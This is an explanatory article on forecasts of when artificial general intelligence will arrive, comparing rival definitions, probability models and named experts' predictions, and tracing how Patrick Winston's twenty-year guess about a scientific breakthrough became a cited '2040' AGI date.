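# Forecasts of when artificial general intelligence will arrive, from the next ten years to Patrick Winston's 2040

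## What a forecast of AGI states

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is hypothetical AI that matches or exceeds people across most or all cognitive tasks. For most of the field's history, engineers built programs that each did one thing, such as playing chess or transcribing speech. An AGI would apply what it learned from one kind of problem to others, including ones nobody had prepared it for. Mark Gubrud used the term in 1997 in a discussion of automated military production and operations, and Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel popularised it around 2002. Several companies now name AGI as their goal, and there is a large literature on when it will arrive.

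The dates in that literature run from the late 2020s to after 2050. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND Corporation review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues from April 2026, connects the range to what people believe about the technology. Those who think today's methods will suffice, given more computing power, expect AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Those who think a few inventions are still missing expect it between the mid-2030s and the 2040s. Those who think deep learning, the technique behind current systems, will run into fundamental limits expect it in the 2050s or later.

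Some of the spread in forecasts has little to do with technology. Forecasters often use "AGI" to mean different achievements, or the same achievement at different points in its history. A single year also doesn't show how unsure they are.

### The rival definitions

The best-known definition of AGI is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It comes from OpenAI's charter, which heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) dates to 2018. The definition doesn't specify which work counts or how to measure "most", and counting tasks, hours or wages could give different answers. A system that does excellent work only when a person breaks each job into steps would not qualify, because it isn't autonomous. Sarma and colleagues omit the word "autonomous" when they paraphrase the definition, which makes it easier to meet.

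Surveys of AI researchers use a harder milestone, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines HLMI for its respondents as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This definition covers every task rather than most, including plumbing and surgery, and requires the machine to cost less than the worker. It exempts only work where being human is itself the point, such as sitting on a jury.

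The same researchers also asked about full automation of labour, which arrives when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Respondents put this some 70 years later than HLMI, although the two ought to come at about the same time, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks.

Transformative AI is a different kind of milestone because it is defined by its effects. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, introduced the term in 2016 for AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Forecasters who need a measurable milestone often use a tenfold acceleration of economic growth, or the automation of a substantial fraction of cognitive labour, instead.

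Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, score a system on ten cognitive abilities against a well-educated adult, with 100% meaning AGI. Their definition uses no economic criterion, and they caution that the score does not directly predict automation.

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts). Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives an unusually exact definition of AGI, which holds AI to a high human standard but exempts physical work.

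| Milestone | What the machine must do | Human yardstick | Does physical work count? | Price or sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI, OpenAI charter | Most economically valuable work, with high autonomy | Humans in general | No exemption | No condition |
| HLMI | Every task | Human workers | Yes | Cheaper than a worker |
| Full automation of labour | Every occupation | Human workers | Yes | Cheaper than a worker |
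| Transformative AI | Change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution | None | Only through its effects | No condition |
| AGI, Hendrycks and colleagues | Reach 100% across ten cognitive abilities | Well-educated adult | No | No condition |
| AGI, Forecasting Research Institute | At least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | 90th-percentile professional | No | On sale, at no more than five times the cost of human labour |

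On paper, HLMI and full automation of labour are the hardest definitions to meet, because a single trade that machines can't take over is enough to leave both unmet. A system could meet the definition in OpenAI's charter years before anyone built a machine that rewires old houses for less than an electrician charges.

The other definitions are harder to put in order. A machine that excelled at research but could not do manual work might transform the economy well before HLMI, while a machine that met the HLMI test could leave growth unchanged for as long as its owners kept it in the laboratory. The ability score is undemanding in that it requires no specialised professional knowledge, but a machine that lacks even one ability fails it. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment (2026)*, the systems that Hendrycks and colleagues tested in 2025 fall short because the test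 requires parity across the whole profile of abilities.

80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticizes the AGI question on Metaculus, a forecasting website, as both too strict and too lax. The question includes robotics, which lags behind, so a system able to do remote office jobs might fail. But a system unable to do most of those jobs might pass, because the question doesn't test whether it can pursue long projects.

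### How the definition moves the date

Sarma and colleagues give two comparisons that show how much a forecast depends on how AGI is defined. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, researchers saw an even chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation of labour by 2116. On Metaculus, the corresponding year was about 2033 in early 2026, under rules that set a lower bar than many definitions of AGI. Sarma and colleagues suspect that this pattern is general, because forecasting websites need targets that can be verified, and these are narrower and so tend to be easier to reach.

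The 14-year difference between the Metaculus and survey forecasts cannot all come from the definition, because the two groups of forecasters differ and more than two years of fast progress separate their answers. The gap between 2047 and 2116 is a better comparison, since both figures come from one survey of one population, but it may owe more to how people react to wording than to any real difference in difficulty.

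The review gives two different definitions of HLMI. Its summary correctly describes HLMI as machines outperforming people at every task, but its chapter on definitions uses the wording of an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, in which a machine need only "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The 2047 forecast is for the stricter definition, so anyone who applies it to the weaker one will think researchers were more pessimistic than they were.

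Sarma and colleagues also write that full automation of labour requires economic deployment, whereas Grace and colleagues told respondents, for both milestones, to "think feasibility, not adoption". Grace and colleagues acknowledge that some respondents may have had adoption in mind anyway. Language models wrote most of the review's prose and the human researchers checked it, which is another reason to take exact wordings from the original surveys.

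If AGI is defined loosely enough, its arrival can be dated to the present. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said that people looking back would probably date the creation of AGI to "about this time", according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. The organisers of ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle environments on which the model had scored as high as 99.9%, replied that such a score does not prove AGI.

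Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" at the same briefing. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took the episode as a sign that AGI is now a marketing term. The philosopher Toby Ord is more forgiving of its vagueness. In *Broad Timelines*, an essay published by Forethought in March 2026, he compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside that hikers can see clearly from the valley and plan for, even though they couldn't say exactly which step took them into it.

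Forecasts would still disagree if the definitions were better. Sarma and colleagues report that even with a fixed definition, people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, reach very different conclusions.

### Four events that share one year

Even with a fixed test, "AGI in 2040" could refer to any of four events.

A scientific breakthrough is the discovery of a method that can lead to AGI. People who think today's methods need only more computing power believe it has already happened. Yann LeCun, a prominent critic of language models, disagrees and wants to replace them with systems that learn how the world works by observing it. A breakthrough date does not indicate how many years of engineering will follow.

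A first system is one machine that passes the test, most likely inside the company that built it and perhaps before any outsider can confirm the result. Computer scientists usually forecast when this will happen, or when something slightly earlier will. When asking about narrower tasks, Grace and colleagues counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get a machine to do it within a year, whether or not it chose to. A task can therefore count as feasible before a machine that does it exists.

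A system that anyone can buy may come later still. The Forecasting Research Institute's test requires that the AGI be commercially available. A company may hold back a system it has built for reasons unrelated to what the system can do. OpenAI, for example, abandoned the planned rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to the model that Brockman praised, over safety concerns.

Widespread use means that firms and public bodies have reorganised enough of their work around the system for the change to show in output or employment figures. Economists usually forecast this event. Sarma and colleagues, who make a similar distinction between capability, deployment and social transformation, give the example of a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045. Both could be right, because they are predicting different events. Interpreting the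 2040 date attributed to Patrick Winston of MIT likewise requires knowing which of the four events he meant.

### A date as a spread of probabilities

A forecast that names a year is usually summarizing a probability distribution, which assigns some chance to every year. The most common summary is the median date, the year by which the forecaster thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving. The median is easy to confuse with the single most likely year, which can be noticeably earlier or later.

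Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has published a probability distribution for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and Forethought reproduces it. The most likely year is 2028, but it would be misleading to report that he "predicts 2028", because he gives only a 27% chance that such AI will arrive by then. His median is 2030, and he gives a 10% chance that it will arrive after 2050.

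A ten-year view, the probability that AGI arrives within ten years of the forecast, avoids some of this trouble. For a forecast made now, that means by the end of 2036. Ord splits Kokotajlo's distribution by American presidential term, with 28% in the current term, 35% in the next and 13% in the one after that, which ends in January 2037. These add up to a ten-year view of about 76%.

Two people can give the same median date for AGI and still disagree about how likely it is in the next ten years. In an invented example, Ada and Ben both give the end of 2040 as their median, 14 years after the end of 2026. Ada thinks she knows what is missing and roughly how long it will take to build. Ben does not know whether current methods will be enough, so he expects AGI either quite soon or after a long delay.

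Suppose Ada and Ben each describe the wait with a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. This rules out negative waits and leaves a long tail of late dates. The chance of arrival within *t* years is Φ(ln(*t*/14)/*s*), where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given value and *s* sets the width. Ada's *s* is 0.25 and Ben's is 1.

| Chance of AGI by the end of | Ada (narrow) | Ben (wide) |
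|---|---|---|
| 2030 | under 0.1% | 11% |
| 2036 | 9% | 37% |
| 2040 | 50% | 50% |
| 2050 | 98% | 71% |

Ben thinks AGI is about four times as likely to arrive within ten years as Ada does, but he also thinks it is much more likely not to have arrived by 2050. If 2036 ended without AGI and they learned nothing else, Ada's median would move slightly, to 2041, while Ben's would jump to 2049.

Real forecasters can be less certain than Ben. Ord's own median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 years to 100. He defines transformative AI as AI that could seize control of the world if its goals were bad and that doubles the pace of science and technology. In an August 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, he kept the 2038 median and would not rule out arrival within nine months.

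Many published dates are also conditional on something else being true. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely it was that most panel members would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert said 80%. The institute then asked when this would happen, assuming it does, and the experts' median was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039.

Multiplying the two gives an unconditional probability of 20% by 2039 (80% of 25%) and 40% by 2050 (80% of 50%). The experts' unconditional median therefore falls after 2050, probably in the later 2050s. Their probability of AGI within ten years is somewhat under 20%, and by 2040 it is slightly above 20%. These figures are approximate, because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

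The survey's 2047 date for HLMI is also conditional, because Grace and colleagues asked respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". For anyone who thinks a great war or a long halt to research is a real possibility, an unconditional forecast would be later than 2047.

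## What Patrick Winston said and where 2040 comes from

Patrick Winston (1943–2019) was an American computer scientist who directed the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) from 1972 to 1997. He later researched story understanding. He thought the ability to tell and follow stories separates human intelligence from that of other primates. His group built a program that read short plot summaries in simple English and answered questions about why the characters acted as they did.

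Lists of AGI predictions credit Winston with the year 2040. The earliest traceable source is a survey by Futurism, a technology news site, which asked researchers and company heads how close they thought we were to the singularity, the moment when machines become more intelligent than people. Winston replied with a number of years, without mentioning 2040, and his estimate was for a scientific discovery rather than for the singularity or AGI.

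### Winston's answer

His answer appears in full in an undated repost of Futurism's *How Far off Is the Singularity?*. He began with a joke. People had been saying for 50 years that human-level intelligence was 20 years away, and he was fine with that, because it would be true eventually. (Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, had indeed predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years.)

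He then pointed out that the singularity was an old idea. Alan Turing had raised it in his 1950 paper on machine intelligence, where he compared minds to piles of uranium. An idea put into most minds fades, like a neutron entering a pile that is too small, but in a few minds it sets off a chain of further ideas. Turing wondered whether a machine could also respond to an idea with such a chain. Winston thought that anyone who considered AI seriously would ask the same thing.

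His serious answer was that nobody can put a date on it. He said the engineers who sent people to the Moon knew from the start that it was possible and needed no breakthrough ideas, whereas a singularity needs "one or more". He therefore asked himself the narrower question of when AI would have its "Watson/Crick moment". James Watson and Francis Crick worked out the structure of DNA in 1953, which showed how living things could copy their genetic information. If "forced into a corner", Winston said, he would answer 20 years, and he was fully confident that this answer would be true eventually.

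Winston ended by repeating his opening joke, giving the 20-year figure he had just made fun of and defending it in almost the same words. He may also have believed it as a rough guess, but he gave no probability and no reason for choosing 20 years over 10 or 40.

A Watson/Crick moment is also only a scientific breakthrough, the first of the four events that an AGI date can refer to. In biology, the later steps took decades. The United States approved the first genetically engineered medicine, human insulin, in 1982, 29 years after the discovery of the double helix. AI might move much faster, since software needs no clinical trials, but Winston's 20 years doesn't include the time for those later steps.

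### How 20 years became 2040

To convert Winston's 20 years into a date, we need to know when he spoke. KurzweilAI, a website founded by the futurist Ray Kurzweil, dates its excerpt from the survey to February 2017. The text as it now stands must be later, because the introduction mentions SoftBank's acquisition of the robot maker Boston Dynamics, which SoftBank announced in June 2017. The introduction also describes Stephen Hawking, who died in March 2018, as still giving warnings, and one respondent mentions his TED talk "from this summer". These details suggest the second half of 2017. Twenty years from then is 2037.

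The year 2040 first appears next to Winston's name in a later Futurism article about an interview with the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber at the World Government Summit in Dubai. The summit meets in February, so the interview took place in February 2018 at the earliest. The writer compared several dates for the singularity and reported that Winston "puts the date at 2040, specifically".

It is unclear how the writer arrived at 2040. The simplest explanation is that the writer rounded up from 2037 or 2038. The writer may instead have confused Winston with another respondent. The survey mentions 2040 once, when the roboticist Raja Chatila says that believers in the singularity expect it "around 2040 to 2045", a view he rejects. Winston may also have given Futurism a second answer that it never published, although nothing suggests that he did.

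The same writer made other forecasts firmer too. Louis Rosenberg, the chief executive of Unanimous AI, had told Futurism that AI would exceed human abilities "possibly as early as 2030". In the later article this became "likely sometime in 2030". Kurzweil's date for the singularity changed from "sometime before 2045" to 2045. Winston's forecast changed the most, because both the event he predicted and its date were different.

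The year then appeared in reference lists. Cem Dilmegani's *AGI/Singularity*, a regularly updated collection of predictions published by the research firm AIMultiple, includes Winston among prominent entrepreneurs and researchers. According to the entry, he mentioned 2040 and emphasized that it "is a date that would occur" but is tough to estimate. The wording is garbled, but it preserves Winston's confidence that AGI will arrive and his doubt that anyone can say when, though it leaves out the 20 years and the breakthrough.

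| Text | What is to arrive | When | How firmly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winston's answer, 2017 | A breakthrough in understanding intelligence | In 20 years, so about 2037 | A guess given under protest |
| Futurism, 2018 or later | The singularity | "2040, specifically" | "Likely" |
| Dilmegani, 2026 | AGI, which the list equates with the singularity | 2040 | Certain to come, hard to date |

Dilmegani has revised the list during 2026. The February edition also gave 2040 as the 2023 researcher survey's date for the arrival of high-level machine intelligence. The survey's actual figure is 2047, and Dilmegani corrected it in the later edition. Dilmegani also updated the entries for Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis as they made new predictions. Winston's entry stays the same because he died in 2019, before the release of any of the systems that led others to change their dates.

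In the February edition, Dilmegani explained that the timeline at the top of the page plots weighted averages of the predictions made in each year, with individual experts as one of the categories. If those predictions include Winston's entry, his reluctant guess about a discovery counts as an AGI date alongside forecasts that people meant as AGI dates.

This doesn't make 2040 a bad forecast, because some surveys and models based on computing power give similar years without relying on Winston, but his name is not extra support for their results.

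### The "pervasive by 2040" version

In a stronger version of the claim, Winston predicted that AGI would be "pervasive by 2040". That would be a forecast of widespread use, the last of the four events, and so much bolder than a forecast of a breakthrough. No source has been found for this wording, and it doesn't match his answer to Futurism, which didn't mention use.

*Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Distributed Ledger Technology* (Carlson, 2019), one plausible origin of the 2040 date, mentions neither Winston nor 2040 in its February 2019 preprint or its July 2019 journal version. The paper, which came out in the year Winston died, proposes a set of rules for keeping AGI safe, many of which would be stored on a blockchain, a shared record that no single party can alter.

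Carlson's own timing is much vaguer. Carlson writes in the preprint that AI will exceed human intelligence "within the next few decades", and in the journal version that AGI will occur "within decades". Carlson supports this with a list of recent successes in Go, poker and the video game Dota 2, and with measures of activity such as the number of AI papers. These showed that the field was growing quickly in 2019, but they can't be converted into a date. Carlson acknowledges that researchers lack a reliable way to measure the distance to AGI, whether in years or in the number of innovations still needed.

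The paper's one estimate of about ten years comes from the creator of Sophia, a robot that received Saudi citizenship. He had claimed that Sophia would reach human-level intelligence in five to ten years. Carlson cites him as an example of a "rogue programmer", someone who might combine other people's inventions into the first human-level AI without anyone's agreement, and calls his motives "possibly naïve". The title of the news item that Carlson cites refers to the singularity, not to human-level intelligence, so here too the predicted event changed between texts. Ten years from the start of 2019 is early 2029.

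### Why a breakthrough has no timetable

Winston's reasoning is more useful than his number. When engineers know that something is possible, they can break the work into parts, estimate each part and add up the estimates. The total may be too low, but it is based on known tasks. When the work depends on an idea nobody has had yet, they can't list the parts. Nobody in 1940 could have said how many years of work remained before the structure of DNA would be discovered, because nobody knew what that work would involve.

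Winston added that the wait depends partly on how many people are working on the problem. Huge numbers of people were studying machine learning by 2017. He expected only a tiny fraction of them to turn to the nature of human intelligence, but they would still far outnumber the people who had worked on it a decade earlier.

Several others in Futurism's survey also thought that something was missing. Pierre Barreau, who ran a company that composes music with AI, thought people would need to understand their own intelligence before they could claim to have built one that surpassed it. Chatila objected that computing power alone isn't intelligence, because a brain's ability to think comes from how its neurons are organised. Gideon Shmuel, the head of a computer-vision company, agreed with Winston that the discovery was unpredictable but was more anxious about it. He thought a way for machines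 to learn broadly by themselves might be five years away at a company like Google, or an hour away in a small laboratory.

Rosenberg rejected the premise. He argued that nature had already produced intelligence by connecting enormous numbers of simple units into networks that adapt, so there was no reason to doubt that engineers could do it too. Although the brain proves that such a network can exist, it doesn't prove that people know how to arrange and train one, which was Chatila's point.

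This is the crux of Winston's argument. If AGI resembles the Moon landing, as Rosenberg thinks, forecasters can try to date it by projecting computing power and engineering effort, but if Winston is right, such projections leave out the most important step.

Winston's argument still allows a forecast, because an event without a timetable can have a probability. Insurers, for example, can price earthquake cover without knowing when the next earthquake will come. But his argument does rule out a narrow range of dates, so "2040, specifically" misrepresents him more than the three-year difference from 2037 suggests.

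### Twenty years as a rate of discovery

A simple model illustrates how wide the range would be, though Winston offered no model and never said that 20 years was his median. Suppose that AGI needs one breakthrough and that the chance of making it is the same every year. If the median wait is 20 years, the chance of success within *t* years is 1 − 2^(−*t*/20), or about 3.4% in any one year and 29% in ten. The middle 80% of the probability covers waits of 3 to 66 years, or roughly 2020 to 2084 if counted from 2017.

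In a process of this kind, a year without success does not bring the breakthrough closer, so the median wait is still 20 years, however long people have been trying. A researcher could therefore have said "20 years" in 1967 and again in 2017, as in Winston's joke, without contradiction. Fifty years of failure would have had a probability of 18%, which is low but not low enough to refute the estimate.

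Winston said "one or more" breakthroughs, however. Suppose that two are needed, that the second can't begin until the first is complete, and that both come at the same constant rate *λ*. The chance of having both within *t* years is 1 − e^(−*λt*)(1 + *λt*). For the median total time to remain 20 years, *λ* must be about 0.084 a year. The chance within ten years then falls to about 21%, because both breakthroughs would have to come early.

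The survey is more than nine years old, and the chances now depend on what has happened since. The table uses the rates that gave a 20-year median in 2017 but starts from the end of 2026.

| Position at the end of 2026 | Last breakthrough by the end of 2036 | By the end of 2040 | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| One needed, not yet made | 29% | 38% | 2046 |
| Two needed, neither made | 21% | 33% | 2046 |
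| Two needed, one already made | 57% | 69% | 2035 |

These percentages are upper limits on the probability of AGI itself because, by assumption, AGI can't come before the last breakthrough it needs, and it may come years later. Winston gave no probability for AGI by 2036 or by 2040, so the percentages are not his.

In this model, the chance of AGI within ten years depends more on how many breakthroughs the field has already made than on how many AGI requires. If AGI requires two, the chance is 21% when neither has been made and 57% when one has. When none has been made, requiring two breakthroughs instead of one lowers the chance by only eight points.

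The assumption of a constant rate is doubtful for a reason Winston gave. If a discovery is more likely when more people work on a problem, the rate should rise as the field grows. Doubling the rate immediately would cut the median wait for one breakthrough from 20 years to 10. But Winston may have already allowed for growth when he said 20. If the rate doubles gradually every ten years and the median remains 20, the chance of a breakthrough in the first ten years is only 21%.

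Carlson gives another reason for doubt. Great discoveries are usually the last step in a chain that many people built, even if they look like sudden leaps in hindsight. Isaac Newton invented calculus in 1665 and Gottfried Leibniz in 1675, which suggests that earlier mathematicians had prepared the way, since two such discoveries would be unlikely to fall so close together if they arrived at random over the centuries. On this view, a breakthrough becomes more likely as its antecedents accumulate, and a forecaster who could recognise them would have some warning. Nobody has an agreed list of the antecedents of AGI, so the objection weakens the model but can't yet be used to build a better one.

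### The route that progress took

Winston expected the discovery to come from people who studied human intelligence. Most of the progress since his death in July 2019 has come instead from developers building ever larger versions of the transformer, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in June 2017, and training them on more data with more computing power. Dilmegani cites a 2024 estimate that the computing power used to train leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year, and attributes about two-thirds of language models' performance to increases in scale. In 2025 a Google DeepMind system earned a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by solving five of the six problems in ordinary language within the time limit.

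None of this depended on a theory of how people think, and the study of the mind has had no discovery that its researchers generally consider comparable to the double helix. Winston has therefore been wrong so far about the route. Machines acquired many of the abilities he hoped to explain, including answering questions about stories, before anyone had explained them.

It is harder to say whether he was wrong that breakthroughs are needed. The transformer may have been one, in which case the first of his "one or more" came in the same year as his answer, and the last row of the table applies. It may instead have been good engineering that made an old idea practical. In that case, either no breakthrough has happened yet or none was ever needed.

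Many researchers still think that something is missing. In a survey for a 2025 panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of the 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, who may be less impressed by scaling than people in companies, and they answered before the systems of 2026 existed. The result also doesn't show whether they thought the missing piece was as small as a better form of memory or as large as a new theory of intelligence.

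Adam Khoja and Laura Hiscott of AI Frontiers, a platform for debate about AI, agree with Winston that AGI requires a breakthrough, but they expect AGI sooner than he did. According to Dilmegani's summary, they use the ten-ability score that Khoja developed with Hendrycks and others, on which GPT-4 reached 27% and GPT-5 reached 57%. They expect ordinary research to close most of the remaining gaps, but they think the ability to keep learning and to store memories from one session to the next will take at least one breakthrough. They still put the chance of AGI at 50% by 2028 and 80% by 2030.

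Khoja and Hiscott expect the breakthrough soon mainly because the major laboratories have made the problem a priority. Winston also linked discovery to how much attention a problem gets, but he still wouldn't go below 20 years. The forecasts may differ because Winston had a larger discovery in mind. He was waiting for an explanation of intelligence, while they are waiting for a solution to a problem that engineers can already describe and test. A machine could pass Khoja and Hiscott's test in 2030, seven years before Winston's 20 years end, without anyone having found that explanation.

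## Predictions by named experts and their record

The table gives the dates predicted by nine well-known experts. Several of the people listed beside Winston have revised their dates, one by years during 2026.

| Expert | Milestone | Date or probability | When stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | A "country of geniuses in a data center" | About 50% within one to three years, 90% within ten | February 2026 |
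| Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind | A system with the full cognitive range of the human brain | Two to three years, no probability | October 2026 |
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | Superintelligence | Possibly "a few thousand days" | September 2024 |
| Shane Legg, co-founder of Google DeepMind | A machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can | 50% by 2028 | October 2023 |
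| Geoffrey Hinton, neural-network pioneer | AI more intelligent than people | 5 to 20 years, "without much confidence" | May 2023 |
| Elon Musk, founder of xAI | AI smarter than the smartest person | Three years | November 2023 |
| Ray Kurzweil, futurist | Human-level AI | 2029 | 2024 |
| Jürgen Schmidhuber, computer scientist | The singularity | About 30 years | 2018 |
| Rodney Brooks, roboticist | AGI | 50% by 2200 | 2018 |

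These forecasts cover different events and were made at different times. Altman, Hinton and Musk were talking about machines that surpass people, which on most definitions is a later stage than AGI. Only the first two forecasts are from 2026. Five of the others are from before 2024, so they show what those experts expected before today's systems existed.

### Who has moved and who has not

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei describes his milestone as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can do anything a person could do through a computer. It works alone for days or weeks, and its owner can run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. It has no body, but in mental work it would exceed most definitions of AGI, so if his date is right, AGI should arrive by then.

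Amodei gave these probabilities to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in a February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He calls the 50% a hunch and is much surer of the 90% for ten years. He attributes about half of the remaining 10% to shocks such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroys its chip factories. The other half reflects doubt about work whose quality is hard to check, such as writing a novel or planning a mission to Mars, because companies can train models most reliably on tasks with verifiable answers. Later in the interview he gave the ten-year figure as "99%, 95%", so it is not a precise estimate. Even the lowest figure implies at least a 90% chance by the end of 2036, and his probability for 2040 can't be lower.

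Amodei's confidence comes from a hypothesis he wrote down in 2017, that progress depends on a few ingredients, such as computing power and broad data, and hardly at all on clever methods. He sees the same pattern in reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and developers reward success, because scores rise steadily each time they multiply the training time. Patel objected that a machine that could learn like a human wouldn't need specially built practice environments to master a spreadsheet. Amodei conceded that models need far more examples than people do and called this a puzzle, but guessed that it wouldn't matter.

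Amodei's date has slipped a little. He told Patel that his hunch in 2024 had been 2026, or maybe 2027, and that he wouldn't be surprised to be off by a year or two. By early 2026 his hunch was one to three years, or 2027 to early 2029. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer and asked the industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed legal speed limits on AI that improves itself. If the industry does slow down and AGI hasn't arrived by his date, it will be hard to say whether his forecast was wrong.

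Hassabis has changed his forecast much more. In December 2025 he told the news site Axios that AGI could be five to ten years away, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. By June 2026 he was saying three to five years, give or take a year, as the Chinese outlet 澎湃新闻 reports in *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). In October he said two to three years in Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*.

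Over ten months, the near end of his range moved from late 2030 to late 2028, and the far end from late 2035 to late 2029. The change may have been less steady than this, since Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) notes that other outlets give longer ranges from early 2026.

Hassabis doesn't seem to have changed his date by loosening his definition of AGI, which is still demanding. He proposes training a system only on what people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. 澎湃新闻 links his new date partly to progress at his drug-discovery company, Isomorphic Labs, and Tom's Guide links it to AI agents that carry out long tasks. The agents are better evidence, since a model that predicts how drugs bind to proteins can do only a small part of what the brain can. In April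 he still listed continual learning, memory and consistent reasoning as unsolved.

Legg's forecast has barely changed in 15 years. At the end of 2011 he wrote on his blog that he was again keeping his forecast, a lognormal distribution with its peak in 2025 and its mean in 2028. In 2023 he still gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. The peak and mean of the 2011 forecast are enough to determine the whole curve. Counted from the end of 2011, the median wait is about 16 years and the width *s*, as defined for Ada and Ben, is about 0.36. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026, the same curve gives a chance of roughly 80% by the end of 2036 and 90% by the end of 2040. These figures are calculated from his old forecast, and he may not agree with them now.

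Kurzweil has predicted since 1999 that AGI will arrive in 2029. At first this made him an extreme optimist, but 2029 is now at the late end of Hassabis's range. Hinton suddenly shortened his forecast in 2023. Until then, he had thought that AI would need 30 to 50 years to overtake people.

Brooks is the firmest sceptic of the nine. In 2018 he began publishing dated predictions and grading them every January. One was that nobody would build a robot as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048.

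### Predictions that have expired

One of Musk's deadlines has passed, and whether it was met is more open to dispute than it was for older deadlines. In 2022 he expected AGI by 2029, according to *Timeline of AI timelines*, an online list of forecasts, but in November 2023 he gave AI three years to surpass the smartest person. When the three years ended, many chief executives were suggesting that AGI already existed, according to TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, though its columnist thought such talk might be premature.

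| Forecast | What was to happen | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, 1958 | A computer is world chess champion | 1968 | Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997 |
| Simon, 1960 | Machines can do any work a man can do | 1980 | Missed |
| I. J. Good, 1962 | A machine educated like a child sets off an explosion in science | 1978 | Missed |
| Marvin Minsky, 1967 | Researchers "substantially" solve artificial intelligence | Within a generation | Missed |
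| Good, 1970 | An "ultraintelligent" machine | 1994, give or take ten years | Missed |
| Hans Moravec, 1988 | Human-level AI | 2010 | Missed |
| Musk, 2023 | AI smarter than the smartest person | November 2026 | Disputed |

Luke Muehlhauser (2016) tracked down many early forecasts for Open Philanthropy and read them in context. Simon first gave the chess forecast in a 1957 talk. It failed both because computers needed 40 years instead of ten and because people learned little about general intelligence from their victory. Some of the first AI researchers had believed that a machine able to play great chess would reveal the core of human thought.

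Simon's better-known twenty-year forecast is usually dated to 1965, when he reprinted it in a book. Muehlhauser dates it to 1960 and doubts that Simon meant anything like HLMI, because Simon expected in the same passage that people would keep jobs involving rough terrain, unusual problems or personal contact. But Simon expected this for economic reasons. He thought people would keep the work in which their disadvantage against machines was smallest, even though machines would be technically able to do all of it. He was not predicting mass unemployment, but he did predict that machines would have these abilities within twenty years, and they did not.

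I. J. Good pushed back his forecast for AGI. In 1959 he guessed it would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5, or about 13 to 30 years. By 1970 his central estimate was 1994, 24 years away. He was unusually careful about uncertainty for his time, but AGI did not arrive within any of his ranges.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in 1965 that the methods of the day would not lead to general intelligence, and Muehlhauser judges him largely right, for roughly the right reasons. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, suspected in 1961 that recognising patterns and translating languages might need a different type of computer, in which many components perform a function together. Both men were assessing particular methods, so their objections do not automatically apply to neural networks, which work much more like the machine Shannon had in mind.

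Forecasters have also been too cautious, especially about single tasks. After Deep Blue's victory in 1997, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told *The New York Times* that computers might need a hundred years or more to beat people at the board game Go. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest Go programs, guessed ten years. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016.

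In 2022 the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave AI about an 8% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so in 2025. One surprise doesn't refute an 8% forecast, and people remember surprises better than tasks that took as long as expected. Driverless cars, by contrast, took longer than many companies had promised.

Because AGI can arrive only once, nobody has a record of forecasting it. Forecasters can instead be judged on their predictions about smaller questions, but these can be hard to score. In 2023 Dario Amodei told Dwarkesh Patel that in three years, talking to a model for an hour would be hard to distinguish from talking to a well-educated person. Patel agrees that this came true, but he had assumed such a model would also automate large parts of office work, and it hadn't.

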